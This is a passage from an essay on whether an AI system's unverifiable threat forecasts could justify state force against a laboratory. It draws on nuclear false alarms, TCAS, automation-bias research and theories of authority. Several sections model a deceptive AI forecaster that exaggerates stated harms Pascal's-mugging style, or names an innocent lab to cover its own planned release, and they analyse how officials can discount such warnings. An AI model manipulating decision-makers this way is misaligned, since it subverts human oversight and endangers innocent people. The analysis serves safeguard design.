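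Petrov had less to check the warning against than the Americans did. The Advisory Board estimated that satellites gave the Soviet Union about 30 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles, while its border radars gave only about 13. For up to 17 minutes, the radars could not have shown whether the satellites were right. Soviet leaders would probably have had ten minutes at most to choose a response. Petrov's reasoning was good, but it depended on an assumption about how the United States would attack, and a small strike aimed at the Soviet leadership could have looked much like the false alarm.

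A frightening alarm can still be very unlikely to be real if attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose the chance of a real attack in a given year is one in 1,000, and the system produces one convincing false alarm a year. Any given alarm then has only about a 0.1% chance of being real. If radars that would detect 99% of real attacks see nothing, the chance falls to about one in 100,000. The radar check helps this much because the causes of a false alarm, such as a bad chip or a bright cloud, do not affect the radar.

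Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had recognized the error and prevented any irrevocable action. But GAO, Congress's auditor, testified in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work Burr describes, argues that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

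All these alarms were false, so they show only that trained people can reject a false warning, not how quickly they would have accepted a true one. The senators worried about this too, and asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of confusing data.

### When pilots must obey the machine

Airline pilots follow a much stricter rule. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and pilots must normally follow its instructions to climb or descend, even if an air traffic controller tells them otherwise.

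TCAS sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft about once a second. Their replies include their altitude, and the time each reply takes to arrive gives the distance. TCAS then estimates how soon the aircraft will be closest to each other:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed.

TCAS estimates the time until two aircraft meet by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Two aircraft eight nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have about 30 seconds. TCAS also uses a minimum distance, because this formula can give too little warning when aircraft drift together slowly. If the aircraft are also likely to be too close in altitude, TCAS issues an instruction, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.

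TCAS chooses an instruction by calculating how far apart the aircraft would be if the pilot climbed or descended, allowing about five seconds for the pilot to react. It generally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, but avoids making the aircraft cross altitudes if the other direction gives enough. The two aircraft's systems also exchange messages so that if one tells its pilots to climb, the other tells its pilots to descend.

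This coordination failed over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev airliner, carrying mostly schoolchildren, and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. A Swiss controller working alone at two screens noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

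The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew, and he repeated his own. German investigators found that he had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had descended against the TCAS instruction. They also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about what pilots should do when TCAS and a controller disagreed. A similar disagreement had nearly caused a collision over Japan in 2001.

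In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow TCAS instructions over a controller's unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop trying to direct that aircraft until the conflict is over.

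One reason for the rule is that TCAS has better information. A controller's radar picture may be several seconds old, which matters when only 30 seconds remain. The other reason is that TCAS coordinates the two aircraft. If one pilot follows TCAS and the other follows a controller who is equally likely to say "climb" or "descend", the aircraft will move in the same direction half the time. If both follow TCAS, they should move apart. Following TCAS would therefore be useful even if it were no better than the controller at choosing a direction. The laboratory forecast offers no similar benefit, because the officials are not trying to coordinate their actions with anyone else's.

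TCAS also erred at Überlingen by not reversing its instructions when both aircraft descended. Engineers later improved the software for such encounters, and they could test the new version by running recorded and simulated encounters through it and counting the collisions. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, takes its advice from a large table that a computer calculates in advance by weighing the risk of collision against the disruption from unnecessary alerts. No pilot could check that calculation in 30 seconds, but regulators can test the advice in millions of simulated encounters, which gives pilots good reason to obey it.

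### How people respond to advice from AI

Experiments suggest that people without such practice often trust machines too much or too little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer.

People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Brief training could therefore make some officials worse at judging an AI's advice. Participants' reliance also depended on how competent the experimenters said the adviser was, so an agency has reason to check a developer's claims before repeating them to its staff.

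In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw images of targets, decided whether they were enemies or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

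The timing of advice matters too. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge fictional defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice misled participants more when they saw it before judging for themselves. The analysts should therefore write down their 0.1% estimate before they see the system's 30%.

People can also rely too much on the absence of a machine warning. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to flag a problem, students with the aid noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. Officials with a good threat forecaster might similarly stop looking at laboratories it had not flagged.

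The opposite mistake is to give up on a good system because it sometimes fails. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a person. One embarrassing raid based on a wrong forecast could lead officials to ignore a system that was still more accurate than their analysts.

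Most participants in these studies were members of the public or students, and they faced no real consequences. The officers in June 1980 did better than Holbrook's participants, probably because they dealt with false signals every day and could look at the sensor data themselves.

### What the laboratory case lacks

A TCAS instruction concerns the next half-minute, and the physics of two moving aircraft is the same in every encounter, so engineers can learn from thousands of similar cases. VRYAN gave no date for the attack it warned about, so another peaceful year could not show that it was wrong. The laboratory forecast has a 60-day limit, but officials have few similar cases to learn from, and a seizure would prevent them from seeing whether the forecast was right.

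The action a warning calls for matters as much as the forecast. People can obey many false alarms if obeying does little harm. A TCAS instruction usually changes a plane's altitude by a few hundred feet, and bomber crews can switch off their engines. For the laboratory, the closest equivalent is an inspection. Suppose a release would be 100 times as bad as a seizure, and an inspection would do 1% of the harm of a seizure but prevent only half of releases. An inspection would then be justified if the probability of a release were above 0.02%, compared with 1% for a seizure. The system's estimate of 30% and the analysts' estimate of 0.1% are both above 0.02%, so officials could order an inspection without first deciding which estimate to believe.

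An independent check is the hardest thing to reproduce. Satellites can detect a missile's heat and radars can detect the radio waves it reflects, but a plot may leave no comparable signs. A second AI system that reads the same files could repeat the first one's mistake, much as four command posts displayed the same simulated attack in 1979. Officials would need to look for a trace that a real plot would probably leave and that the system had not already used. If 90% of real plots would leave such a trace and inspectors found none, the system's 30% estimate should fall to about 4%. If only half would leave one, the estimate should fall to about 18%.

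## Does forecasting better give a right to authorize force?

Even if the officials believe the system's 30% forecast, somebody still needs the right to order the seizure. A right to decide what others must do is *practical authority*, whereas epistemic authority affects only what others should believe. In *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Enoch also distinguishes a state's power to create duties from its permission to enforce its commands. For example, the police might have permission to break down the laboratory's door even if nobody inside had a duty to open it.

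### Raz's case for following whoever does better

Joseph Raz, who also supplied the main argument for preemption, offers the theory of authority most favourable to a superior forecaster. Under his *normal justification thesis*, a person is subject to another's authority if she would conform better to the reasons she already has by following the other's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that Raz sees authority as a service to the people under it. They don't have to elect it, and their consent plays only a marginal role.

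The officials already have reasons to stop releases and to leave harmless people alone. If a release is 100 times as bad as a seizure, following the system's correct forecasts will do much less harm than trusting the analysts and waiting, so by their own standards the officials should follow the system.

But someone has to decide how bad a seizure is before a 30% forecast can become an order, and Raz requires directives to rest on reasons that already apply to the people who must obey. A system that issued the orders itself could have perfect probabilities but give wrongful detention a tenth of the weight it deserves. It would then seize laboratories at a 0.1% risk when the right threshold is 1%. If 1,000 laboratories each had a 0.5% risk of a release, it would seize them all to stop five releases, doing twice as much harm as it prevented. People who obeyed this system would conform less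 well to the reasons that apply to them, even though every forecast was right.

The thesis also has to hold for each person expected to obey. A technician who is not planning a release has better evidence of that than any forecaster, though the system may have better evidence about her colleagues. If everyone at the laboratory is innocent, obeying a detention order does not help any of them prevent a release. They may still have a more general reason to cooperate. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club that bans inflatable toys from its marina. Members who don't care about toys still have a reason to obey, because they want someone to run the club well. The staff might similarly want a working scheme for preventing pandemics, but that is a reason to obey whoever runs the scheme, even if another system or person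 forecasts better.

Raz also holds that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Whom to marry is a plausible example. An official can hardly claim this about a pathogen, because other people would die from his mistakes. A political community has a better claim, and might want to decide for itself how many innocent people it is willing to detain to prevent a pandemic, even if an AI would choose slightly better. Placani doubts that people can always weigh the value of deciding for oneself against the value of deciding well, because the two may have no common measure.

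Secrecy creates another difficulty. Kirby quotes Raz's statement that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects", meaning that they could establish it with as much inquiry as the matter deserves. The staff could not do this if the government classified the system's record. Kirby thinks other parts of Raz's work do not include this requirement, and that Raz has to choose whether to keep it. If he drops it, he can no longer say that people who obey an authority are still relying on their own judgment.

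Even a public record may not be enough if the system is far more capable than the people judging it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers Raz's theory the most promising route to legitimate AI authority, but argues that its conditions become harder to satisfy as the gap in ability grows. People would need to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and a superior system could influence the measures they use to judge it. *Authority and Expertise* describes a similar problem for human experts. An expert's authority is meant to make up for the unreliability of the people who obey it, so it fails if obeying the expert makes them unreliable in much the same way. Officials who cannot judge a laboratory may be equally unable to judge when a question is beyond the system's competence.

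Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, makes the more basic objection that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. An investor might get richer by obeying a brilliant adviser and be foolish to ignore him, but he would have no right to fine her for disobeying. One could reply that the investor risks only her own money, while the laboratory may threaten everyone. Such a threat is a good reason to allow force, and the forecast is evidence that it exists. But any official with the power to act on good evidence could use the forecast, and this argument does not give the forecaster a right to command the police.

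### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the *expert/boss fallacy*. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, notes that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's expertise. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority must have another source. Expertise cannot be that source, partly because people disagree about who the experts are. Estlund argues that even if the pope knew God's will, this would not entitle a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

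He proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. A mistaken view can still qualify, but crazy and vicious views do not, so a racist's objection to equality has no weight.

An AI forecaster with a public record is a better candidate than a priest, because anyone can check whether the events it predicted happened, whatever their religion or politics. Reasonable people could still doubt that its skill extends to plots, or that it is honest. With the alarm rates used earlier, someone who had been 99.9% confident in its honesty would treat the 30% forecast as 28.6%, and someone who had been 95% confident would treat it as 8.3%. Both positions are reasonable, and both people would support a seizure if a release were 100 times as bad, since both figures are above 1%. They would disagree if it were only ten times as bad. A record can therefore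 meet part of Estlund's requirement even when people's estimates differ, provided that every reasonable estimate falls on the same side of the threshold. That condition is much easier to meet for an inspection than for a seizure.

No forecasting record can show how many innocent people a government may detain to stop one release. Someone could accept all of the system's probabilities and still think it is always wrong to detain innocent people. That view is surely reasonable, although many societies reject its strictest form, since their quarantine laws confine people who are infected through no fault of their own.

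The economist Bryan Caplan, debating Estlund in Cato Unbound (2006), replied that "because I know best" seems a much better answer to "What makes you boss?" than "because there are more of us". Mulligan argues that Estlund's test would rule out democracy along with every other plausible arrangement. Mulligan would be right if the test allowed any reasonable objection to defeat a government. Estlund holds that democracy is the most accurate of the generally acceptable procedures. One advantage of democracy here is that people can accept a court or a parliament without first agreeing on who knows best. A court could then use an AI system's forecast as evidence without requiring citizens who distrust the system to accept it as their ruler.

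Another reply appeals to the incompetence of the people who now hold power. In an article discussed in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Jason Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote, and denies that he is committing Estlund's fallacy. A similar argument applies to officials who ignore a forecaster they know to be better than their analysts. Officials who leave the laboratory alone are also making a decision for everyone who might catch the pathogen. This is a strong argument against those officials, but it supports replacing them with more competent ones at least as well as it supports giving their powers to the system.

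Estlund thinks that if it would be morally wrong to refuse consent to an arrangement, such as a fair jury system, the arrangement has authority as if people had consented. Perhaps it would be wrong to refuse consent to a scheme that reliably prevented pandemics. But Estlund finds this argument plausible for authority "rather than coercion or other invasive actions". It might give the staff a duty to open the door without giving the police the permission they need to break it down.

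### Who is owed an explanation?

Even a correct decision by a competent official can wrong the people it affects if nobody can tell how the official made it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, holds that those who govern must have the right to use power, use it for good ends and follow proper procedures. Citizens must also be able to tell that the right is real and the procedures are proper. He imagines a town that picks 100 litter wardens at random, tells only them, and keeps no record. When a warden orders a resident to pick up litter, she cannot tell that he is a warden. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him authority over her. Police who said a classified system had authorized their raid would be in much the same position as the warden.

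Lazar wants to know what rules the decision followed, what evidence it used, whether similar cases were treated alike, whether a small change in the data would have reversed it, and who was responsible. He does not demand an account of the model's arithmetic. A government could supply most of what he asks for in the laboratory case. It could publish a rule that allows seizures above a 1% risk, list the kinds of data the system uses, and report what happens to the forecast when testers change the staff's nationality in the data.

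But Lazar also thinks that people facing an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and reasons for it and defend themselves. An unverifiable forecast cannot fully meet this requirement. Even if the staff see every file, they cannot rebut reasoning that nobody can state, and an explanation written afterwards may not match the reasoning that produced the forecast.

One objection is that accuracy matters more than understanding, since most patients would choose a mysterious treatment that works over a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar answers that government often lacks features that medicine has: researchers can run randomized trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. A randomized trial of seizing laboratories would mean leaving some dangerous ones alone, and the police and an innocent technician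 do not share a goal as a doctor and patient do.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle for him because he thinks decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community. An army should explain its targeting to elected representatives in a secure room, but it need not explain it to the enemy. He adds that a person harmed by a decision with a good enough justification may often have no valid complaint, even if the procedure was improper, though this would be hard to tell the staff of a harmless laboratory.

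Lazar accepts that a sufficiently valuable goal could make improper power permissible if no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable, though some wrong would remain. A government facing a likely pandemic might therefore be right to seize a laboratory without proper authority and still owe its staff an apology and compensation. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) takes a much stricter position on AI that governs. It says researchers should aim to prevent the deployment of all-powerful systems, because making them reliably beneficial would not give them the authority to rule.

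### Can voters approve what they do not understand?

Voters could try to supply the missing authority by passing a law that lets the government act on the system's forecasts. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) raise two objections while discussing AI that works out what the public wants, and both also apply to threat forecasts. They argue that political consent must be informed, and that people cannot commit themselves to something they don't understand. Consent must also be conditional, and it would stop being so if people thought they were dealing with a superior mind, "for who is qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent?" Lazar similarly argues that a man who follows his horoscope in everything and happens to do well is less in charge of his life than someone who makes the same choices for reasons he understands.

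The reply to the first objection is that people can understand what a procedure does without understanding how it works. In England and the United States, criminal juries normally give no reasons for their verdicts, yet the state imprisons people based on those verdicts. Estlund uses juries to show how a procedure can bind people even when it gets the answer wrong. A law about the laboratory system could state its record, its threshold, and that about 70 of every 100 seizures made at a forecast probability of 30% are expected to hit harmless laboratories. Voters who approved that law would know more about what they were accepting than most people know about their government's powers.

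But the jury comparison has limits. Jurors keep their reasoning secret, but the evidence is presented in open court, where the defendant can answer it. Jurors must also be sure of guilt, or nearly sure, so a 30% chance would never be enough to convict.

The objection about unconditional consent is harder to answer. Rome limited its dictators to six months, and Rost recalls that Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned after sixteen days. According to Rost, the arrangement worked because other Romans could watch a dictator and punish him for overstaying. A law on AI forecasts could easily include an expiry date, but suppose that shortly before the renewal vote, the system forecasts a 20% chance of a pandemic if the law lapses. Voters who always defer to the system will renew the law every time it gives such a warning. To keep their consent conditional, they would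 have to decide on renewal without relying on the system's forecast, just as a judge may not hear a case about himself. They would also need independent evidence of the system's mistakes, and the seizures make that evidence scarce.

### Experts who can already close a building

Some experts can already order force on grounds that most people could not assess, and they get this power from the law. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) notes that legal authority always depends on a rule that confers the power within a particular legal system. For example, a statute lets a health inspector close a meat plant, but a professor has no such power even if she knows far more about bacteria.

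Courts have sometimes let such experts act first and justify their actions later. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), health officials had told a cold storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. When the company refused, the officials stopped deliveries to its warehouse. The US Supreme Court held that a city could destroy unfit food without holding a hearing first, partly because the owner could sue afterwards and the officials' opinion would not settle in that suit whether the food had been unfit.

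Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, an officer can close a food business immediately if it poses an imminent risk to health, but the closure lapses unless the authority applies to a court within three days. The authority must compensate the owner unless the court is satisfied that the risk existed. In California, engineers who inspect buildings after an earthquake can post a red placard that bars entry. Their published manual lists the signs of danger, such as a leaning storey or a building that has shifted off its foundations, and the owner can ask another engineer to examine the same building.

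Experts have also been held liable for their mistakes. In *Miller v. Horton* (1891), a town's health board had killed a horse because state commissioners said it had glanders, a contagious disease. The horse turned out to be healthy, and the highest court in Massachusetts held the board members personally liable. American law has since become more protective of officials. In suits over constitutional rights, they are usually liable only if they violated a clearly established right.

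A narrow field would be the easiest requirement for an AI forecaster to meet. A law could restrict the system to forecasting deliberate releases of pathogens within 60 days, though Rost warns that a system better than people at many things would create constant pressure to widen its remit. The government could also publish the system's record and the threshold for action. But if the forecast came from thousands of faint patterns, the government could not publish an equivalent of the engineers' list of warning signs.

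A quick appeal is possible. Within three days, a judge could check that the right people had approved the seizure, correct false information in the files and have the system run again. But the appeal would achieve less than usual, because a second expert can examine poultry or a cracked wall but not a release that has not happened. If the British rule applied and the judge required more than the forecast, the closure would end and the government would have to pay. That seems reasonable when the government cannot prove its grounds for acting, although it could also let a dangerous laboratory reopen.

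An AI cannot be held personally liable because it has no money, career or liberty to lose. Courts have instead tried to keep a human in charge. Rost describes *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing but barred them from letting it determine the sentence. The company kept its method secret, and later research found that the score predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers did. A judge can overrule such a score with some confidence, but an official may almost never dare to overrule a system with a far better record than his own, even if he is legally just as free to do so.

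### Who answers for a mistaken seizure?

When forecasts correctly put the chance of a threat at 30%, most of the laboratories seized will be harmless, so finding a harmless laboratory does not prove that anyone made a mistake. Blame requires a specific fault, such as a developer exaggerating the system's record or an official leaving the vaccine programme out of the files. A rule that compensated only the victims of negligence would therefore give nothing to most of the innocent people affected.

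An official who defers to the system and orders the seizure should answer for it, because he chose to rely on the forecast and could have ordered an inspection. He could argue that he followed the best forecaster available, and that might be a good defence. It should protect him from punishment, but it is no reason for the staff to bear the cost of the seizure. The public should pay that cost, because the government acted for the public's benefit.

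Suppose the government defers to the system and pays $5 million to each seized laboratory that was harmless, and that searches reliably show afterwards which ones were. If the system is right, 100 seizures will stop 30 releases and cost $350 million in compensation, or about $12 million per release stopped. If the analysts are right, the same seizures will cost almost $500 million and have about a one-in-ten chance of stopping a single release. Money would be a poor remedy for a long detention, but having to pay would give officials a reason to care whether the system was right.

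If the AI decides and the police carry out its orders, no official chose this particular seizure. Revel and Pénigaud argue that language models cannot be accountable because they have no moral responsibility for what they produce. Switching the system off would prevent further mistakes, but it would not be a punishment. Responsibility has to fall on the people who gave it power, set its threshold and kept it running. Lazar wants explanations to identify these people, since complex systems make it easy for them to hide. His example is Australia's "Robodebt" system, which sent welfare recipients thousands of debt notices based on an income-averaging method that it should never have used. A royal commission reported in 2023 that ministers and senior officials had been at fault. It could find them at fault because the error was a simple rule that people had chosen. If the error were buried in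 a forecasting model, the only human choice left to blame might be the decision to install it.

When voters approve the rule in advance, they share the responsibility. *Public Conception of Political Authority* holds that an authority is legitimate when it acts "in our name", which makes its decisions attributable to citizens. But voters cannot be dismissed for a bad decision, and the majority may be approving a risk that falls almost entirely on a few thousand laboratory workers. Citizens can answer for the rule by compensating its victims and by changing it when it fails. Their vote does not excuse a careless seizure, so the minister who ran the scheme and the official who signed the order should still answer for how they used the rule.

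## Should force on unverifiable forecasts be refused, and what rules are less strict?

A government could avoid many of these difficulties by promising never to use force on the basis of an AI's unverifiable forecast alone. Under this *refusal rule*, such a forecast could still start an inquiry. Officials who received the 30% forecast could not force their way into the laboratory, but they could reread their files, interview former employees or carry out an inspection that the laboratory had agreed to when it got its licence.

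A rule against using force on a forecast "by itself" could still allow force when officials combine the forecast with weak evidence. Suppose they discover an odd purchase that is ten times as likely at a dangerous laboratory as at a harmless one. Without the forecast, the purchase would raise the analysts' estimate that the laboratory is dangerous from 0.1% to only about 1%. But if officials start from 8.3%, their estimate after considering the system's forecast and allowing for possible deception, the same purchase raises it to about 48%. Letting them combine the two would encourage them to search for any odd fact, and most harmless laboratories have one. The refusal rule is much stronger if the confirmed evidence has to justify force without the forecast.

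### Who could pull the lever

The main argument for refusing force is that whoever controls the forecasts would otherwise control the police, and perhaps the army. A deceptive system could get a rival developer's laboratory closed. A minister who had tampered with an honest system could get soldiers to arrest the judges who were about to review it. Under the refusal rule, either could still cause an inquiry, but no force could be used unless investigators found evidence of a plot that did not exist.

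American courts have faced a similar problem with anonymous tips. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told Miami police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found one. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, a Florida appeals court approved the search because it considered the alternative, waiting until he brandished or used the gun, "unacceptable". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The caller had described the young man accurately, but anyone passing the bus stop could have done that, and the description did not show that the caller knew about a gun. The justices worried that an exception for guns would let people have their enemies searched by making a false call.

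The tip was true, so the case also shows that refusing to act on an unverified report can mean missing a real threat. The justices did not decide whether police would need less evidence to act on a report of a bomb. They also distinguished anonymous callers from known informants, whose reputation police can assess and whom they can hold responsible for lying. An AI forecaster falls between the two, since it can have a reputation but cannot be punished.

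The European Union refuses some AI forecasts about crime. Its AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. According to *Recital 42*, published by the European Commission, this is because authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour.

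The ban would probably not protect the laboratory. It does not cover AI that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, and it generally does not cover risk assessments of companies. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, and a government would probably say that a system that looks for engineered pathogens is one of these.

### The price of ignoring a true warning

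To estimate the harm from refusing to use force, suppose a release would do 2,000 units of harm and a seizure would do 40. A seizure prevents 80% of releases, so if a release is coming, it prevents 1,600 units of harm on average. Seizure therefore does less expected harm than refusal when the probability of a release is above 2.5% (40 ÷ 1,600).

Now add the licensed inspection, which I will treat as a search that costs 1 unit, finds a real plot 90% of the time and never finds a false one. Officials who search first seize the laboratory only if they find a plot. If *p* is the probability of a release, the expected benefits compared with doing nothing are

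seize at once: 1,600*p* − 40

search first: 0.9*p* × (1,600 − 40) − 1.

| Officials' estimate | Seize at once | Search first |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (they fully trust the system) | 440 | 420 |
| 8.3% (they allow for deception) | 93 | 116 |
| 0.1% (they believe the analysts) | −38 | 0.4 |

Distrust therefore changes the best choice, which switches at a starting probability of about 20%. If officials fully trust the 30% forecast, an empty search still leaves a 4% risk, which is above the threshold, so they might as well seize the laboratory immediately. If they start at 8.3%, an empty search lowers the risk to about 0.9%, and they should leave the laboratory alone.

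For the doubtful officials, the refusal rule costs nothing, because searching first is what they should do anyway. It costs more as the system becomes more accurate and people have better reason to trust it. An accurate forecaster can separate dangerous laboratories from harmless ones more sharply, so more of its warnings will carry high probabilities. The cost also depends on how many plots a search can find:

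| Fully trusted forecast | Seize at once | Search that finds 90% of plots | Search that finds 50% of plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 440 | 420 | 233 |
| 60% | 920 | 841 | 467 |
| 90% | 1,400 | 1,263 | 701 |

Each refusal to act on a trusted 90% forecast results in a loss of 137 units if the search for evidence is good and 699 if it is poor. The larger figure is more than a third of the loss from a disaster. The loss would be greatest for plots that left no traces people could find, which are also the plots for which a superhuman forecaster would be most valuable.

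The search might also warn the plotters. If some of them then released the pathogen before the police could return, searching first would save less. At 8.3%, searching first is still the better choice as long as fewer than about one in five real plotters would do this.

### Bigger threats and Pascal's mugging

So far the officials have supplied the figure for harm. Suppose instead that the system also estimates the harm, and describes a new kind of pathogen that the analysts had never considered and would otherwise give no chance at all. The higher the harm, the lower the action threshold, and the less the officials need to trust the system before its 30% forecast justifies a seizure:

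| Stated harm | Action threshold | Chance of honesty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 1 in 12 |
| 200,000 | 0.025% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 20 million | 0.00025% | 1 in 120,000 |

If officials simply compare expected harms, a forecast of 200,000 units of harm would justify seizing the laboratory even if they were 99.9% sure that the system was lying. Above about 5,600 units, the search no longer helps, because the 0.9% risk that remains after it finds nothing is enough to justify a seizure. A strategic forecaster whose warning had failed could try again with a disaster three times as bad.

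Philosophers call this kind of problem *Pascal's mugging*. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a magical reward tomorrow. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger would keep a promise like this is one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day to him. The expected gain is almost 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

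Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* in 2007. He points out that the size of a promise can grow much faster than the length of its description. In one mathematical notation, adding a single symbol turns 27 into more than 7 trillion. If people judge how plausible a claim is partly by how simple it is, a mugger can always name a number large enough to outweigh their doubts.

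An AI forecaster could argue like the mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, who relies on plausible facts about the long-term future, rather than magic, and on the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect that future. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes an estimate by Bostrom that future civilization could support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Bostrom calculated that even if this estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth vastly more than a billion lives. If officials reasoned this way, an AI system could justify almost any seizure to them by connecting a laboratory to human extinction, however weakly.

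### Can officials resist the mugger?

Pascal's first mistake may have been to give his odds before he knew what the mugger would promise. In Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), he insists on hearing the promise first, then lets his probability fall as the promise grows. For *x* happy days, he gives odds of

1 ÷ (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)),

so the expected reward never reaches a millionth of a day. The mugger replies that his boss has arranged for 2ˣ other people to make the same promise silently, which makes the expected reward unlimited again. Pascal can choose odds that fall faster still, but the mugger complains that he is inventing them just to keep his wallet.

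Honest systems seldom raise dramatic alarms, which gives officials a better reason to lower their trust when they hear one. Suppose an honest system would raise an alarm about 2,000 units of harm in 1% of periods, as before, but one about 200,000 units in only 0.01%, while a deceptive system would raise either one in 50%. The larger alarm would reduce officials' confidence that the system is honest from 95% to about 0.4%. Multiplying the stated harm by 100 would then raise the expected benefit of seizing at once only from about 92 units to 142, and further exaggeration would add almost nothing.

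A seizure would still look worthwhile at that point, even though it would be 99.9% likely to hit a harmless laboratory. But searching first would be better, and a search that found nothing would again be a reason to stop. This answer preserves the search as a safeguard, provided that honest alarms become rarer at least as fast as the stated harm grows. Otherwise, a liar can still succeed by exaggerating the harm.

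The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar "leverage penalty" for claims that one person's choice will have huge effects. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could apply to claims probable enough to take seriously. Forecasts of engineered pandemics could be among them, since such pandemics are possible and somebody may one day have to decide whether to stop one. The penalty should reflect how often honest forecasters give such warnings, which is hard to estimate for a disaster that has never happened.

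Another answer is to treat very small probabilities as zero. This would stop Bostrom's mugger, but it would not help much with an 8.3% risk. It could also lead officials to overlook a danger that they had divided into small risks. If they ignored every risk below 0.1%, they would ignore 2,000 laboratories with a 0.05% risk each, even though one release would be expected among them.

*Exceeding Expectations* proposes a less abrupt alternative based on *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if, for every level of outcome, its chance of doing that well or better is at least as high, and for some level it is higher. Considered alone, seizing the laboratory does not dominate waiting, because waiting has the best possible outcome if the laboratory is harmless. Once people account for their uncertainty about everything else that affects the outcome, many ordinary gambles with a higher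 expected value become dominant, but gambles that depend on sufficiently tiny chances of enormous payoffs do not. Officials could then reject the most extreme muggings without giving up expected value in ordinary cases, though they would still find it difficult to decide how to respond to an alarm with a probability of several per cent.

Hiller and Hasan prefer a "many muggers" reply. Pascal can discount a tiny chance of a great reward if refusing carries many similar chances that nobody has mentioned. The officials similarly face an unmentioned chance that seizing the laboratory causes a disaster. The laboratory might be developing the vaccine that would stop the next pandemic, or a deceptive system might have named the lab because it could detect a release the system was planning.

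This reply is less convincing against a forecaster with a good record, because its warnings are evidence that a release is more likely than those alternatives. It is stronger when officials suspect deception. After the original alarm, they think there is about a 28% chance that the system is honest. A seizure reduces the risk of disaster by 24 percentage points if the system is honest, so the expected reduction is about 6.6 points. If the system is deceptive, about a 9% chance that the seizure causes an equally large disaster would cancel this benefit. Exaggerating the harm would not help the system, because it would increase the expected benefit and the expected harm of a seizure equally.

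### What changes when the rule is permanent?

A rule of always seizing the named laboratory would have the same average benefit per alarm as a single seizure at 8.3%, although the two decisions can look different. In the earlier example of 10,000 periods, honest systems raised 95 alarms and deceptive ones raised 250. Under the rule, seizures after honest alarms would save 41,800 units and seizures after deceptive ones would lose 9,600, for an average benefit of 93 units per alarm.

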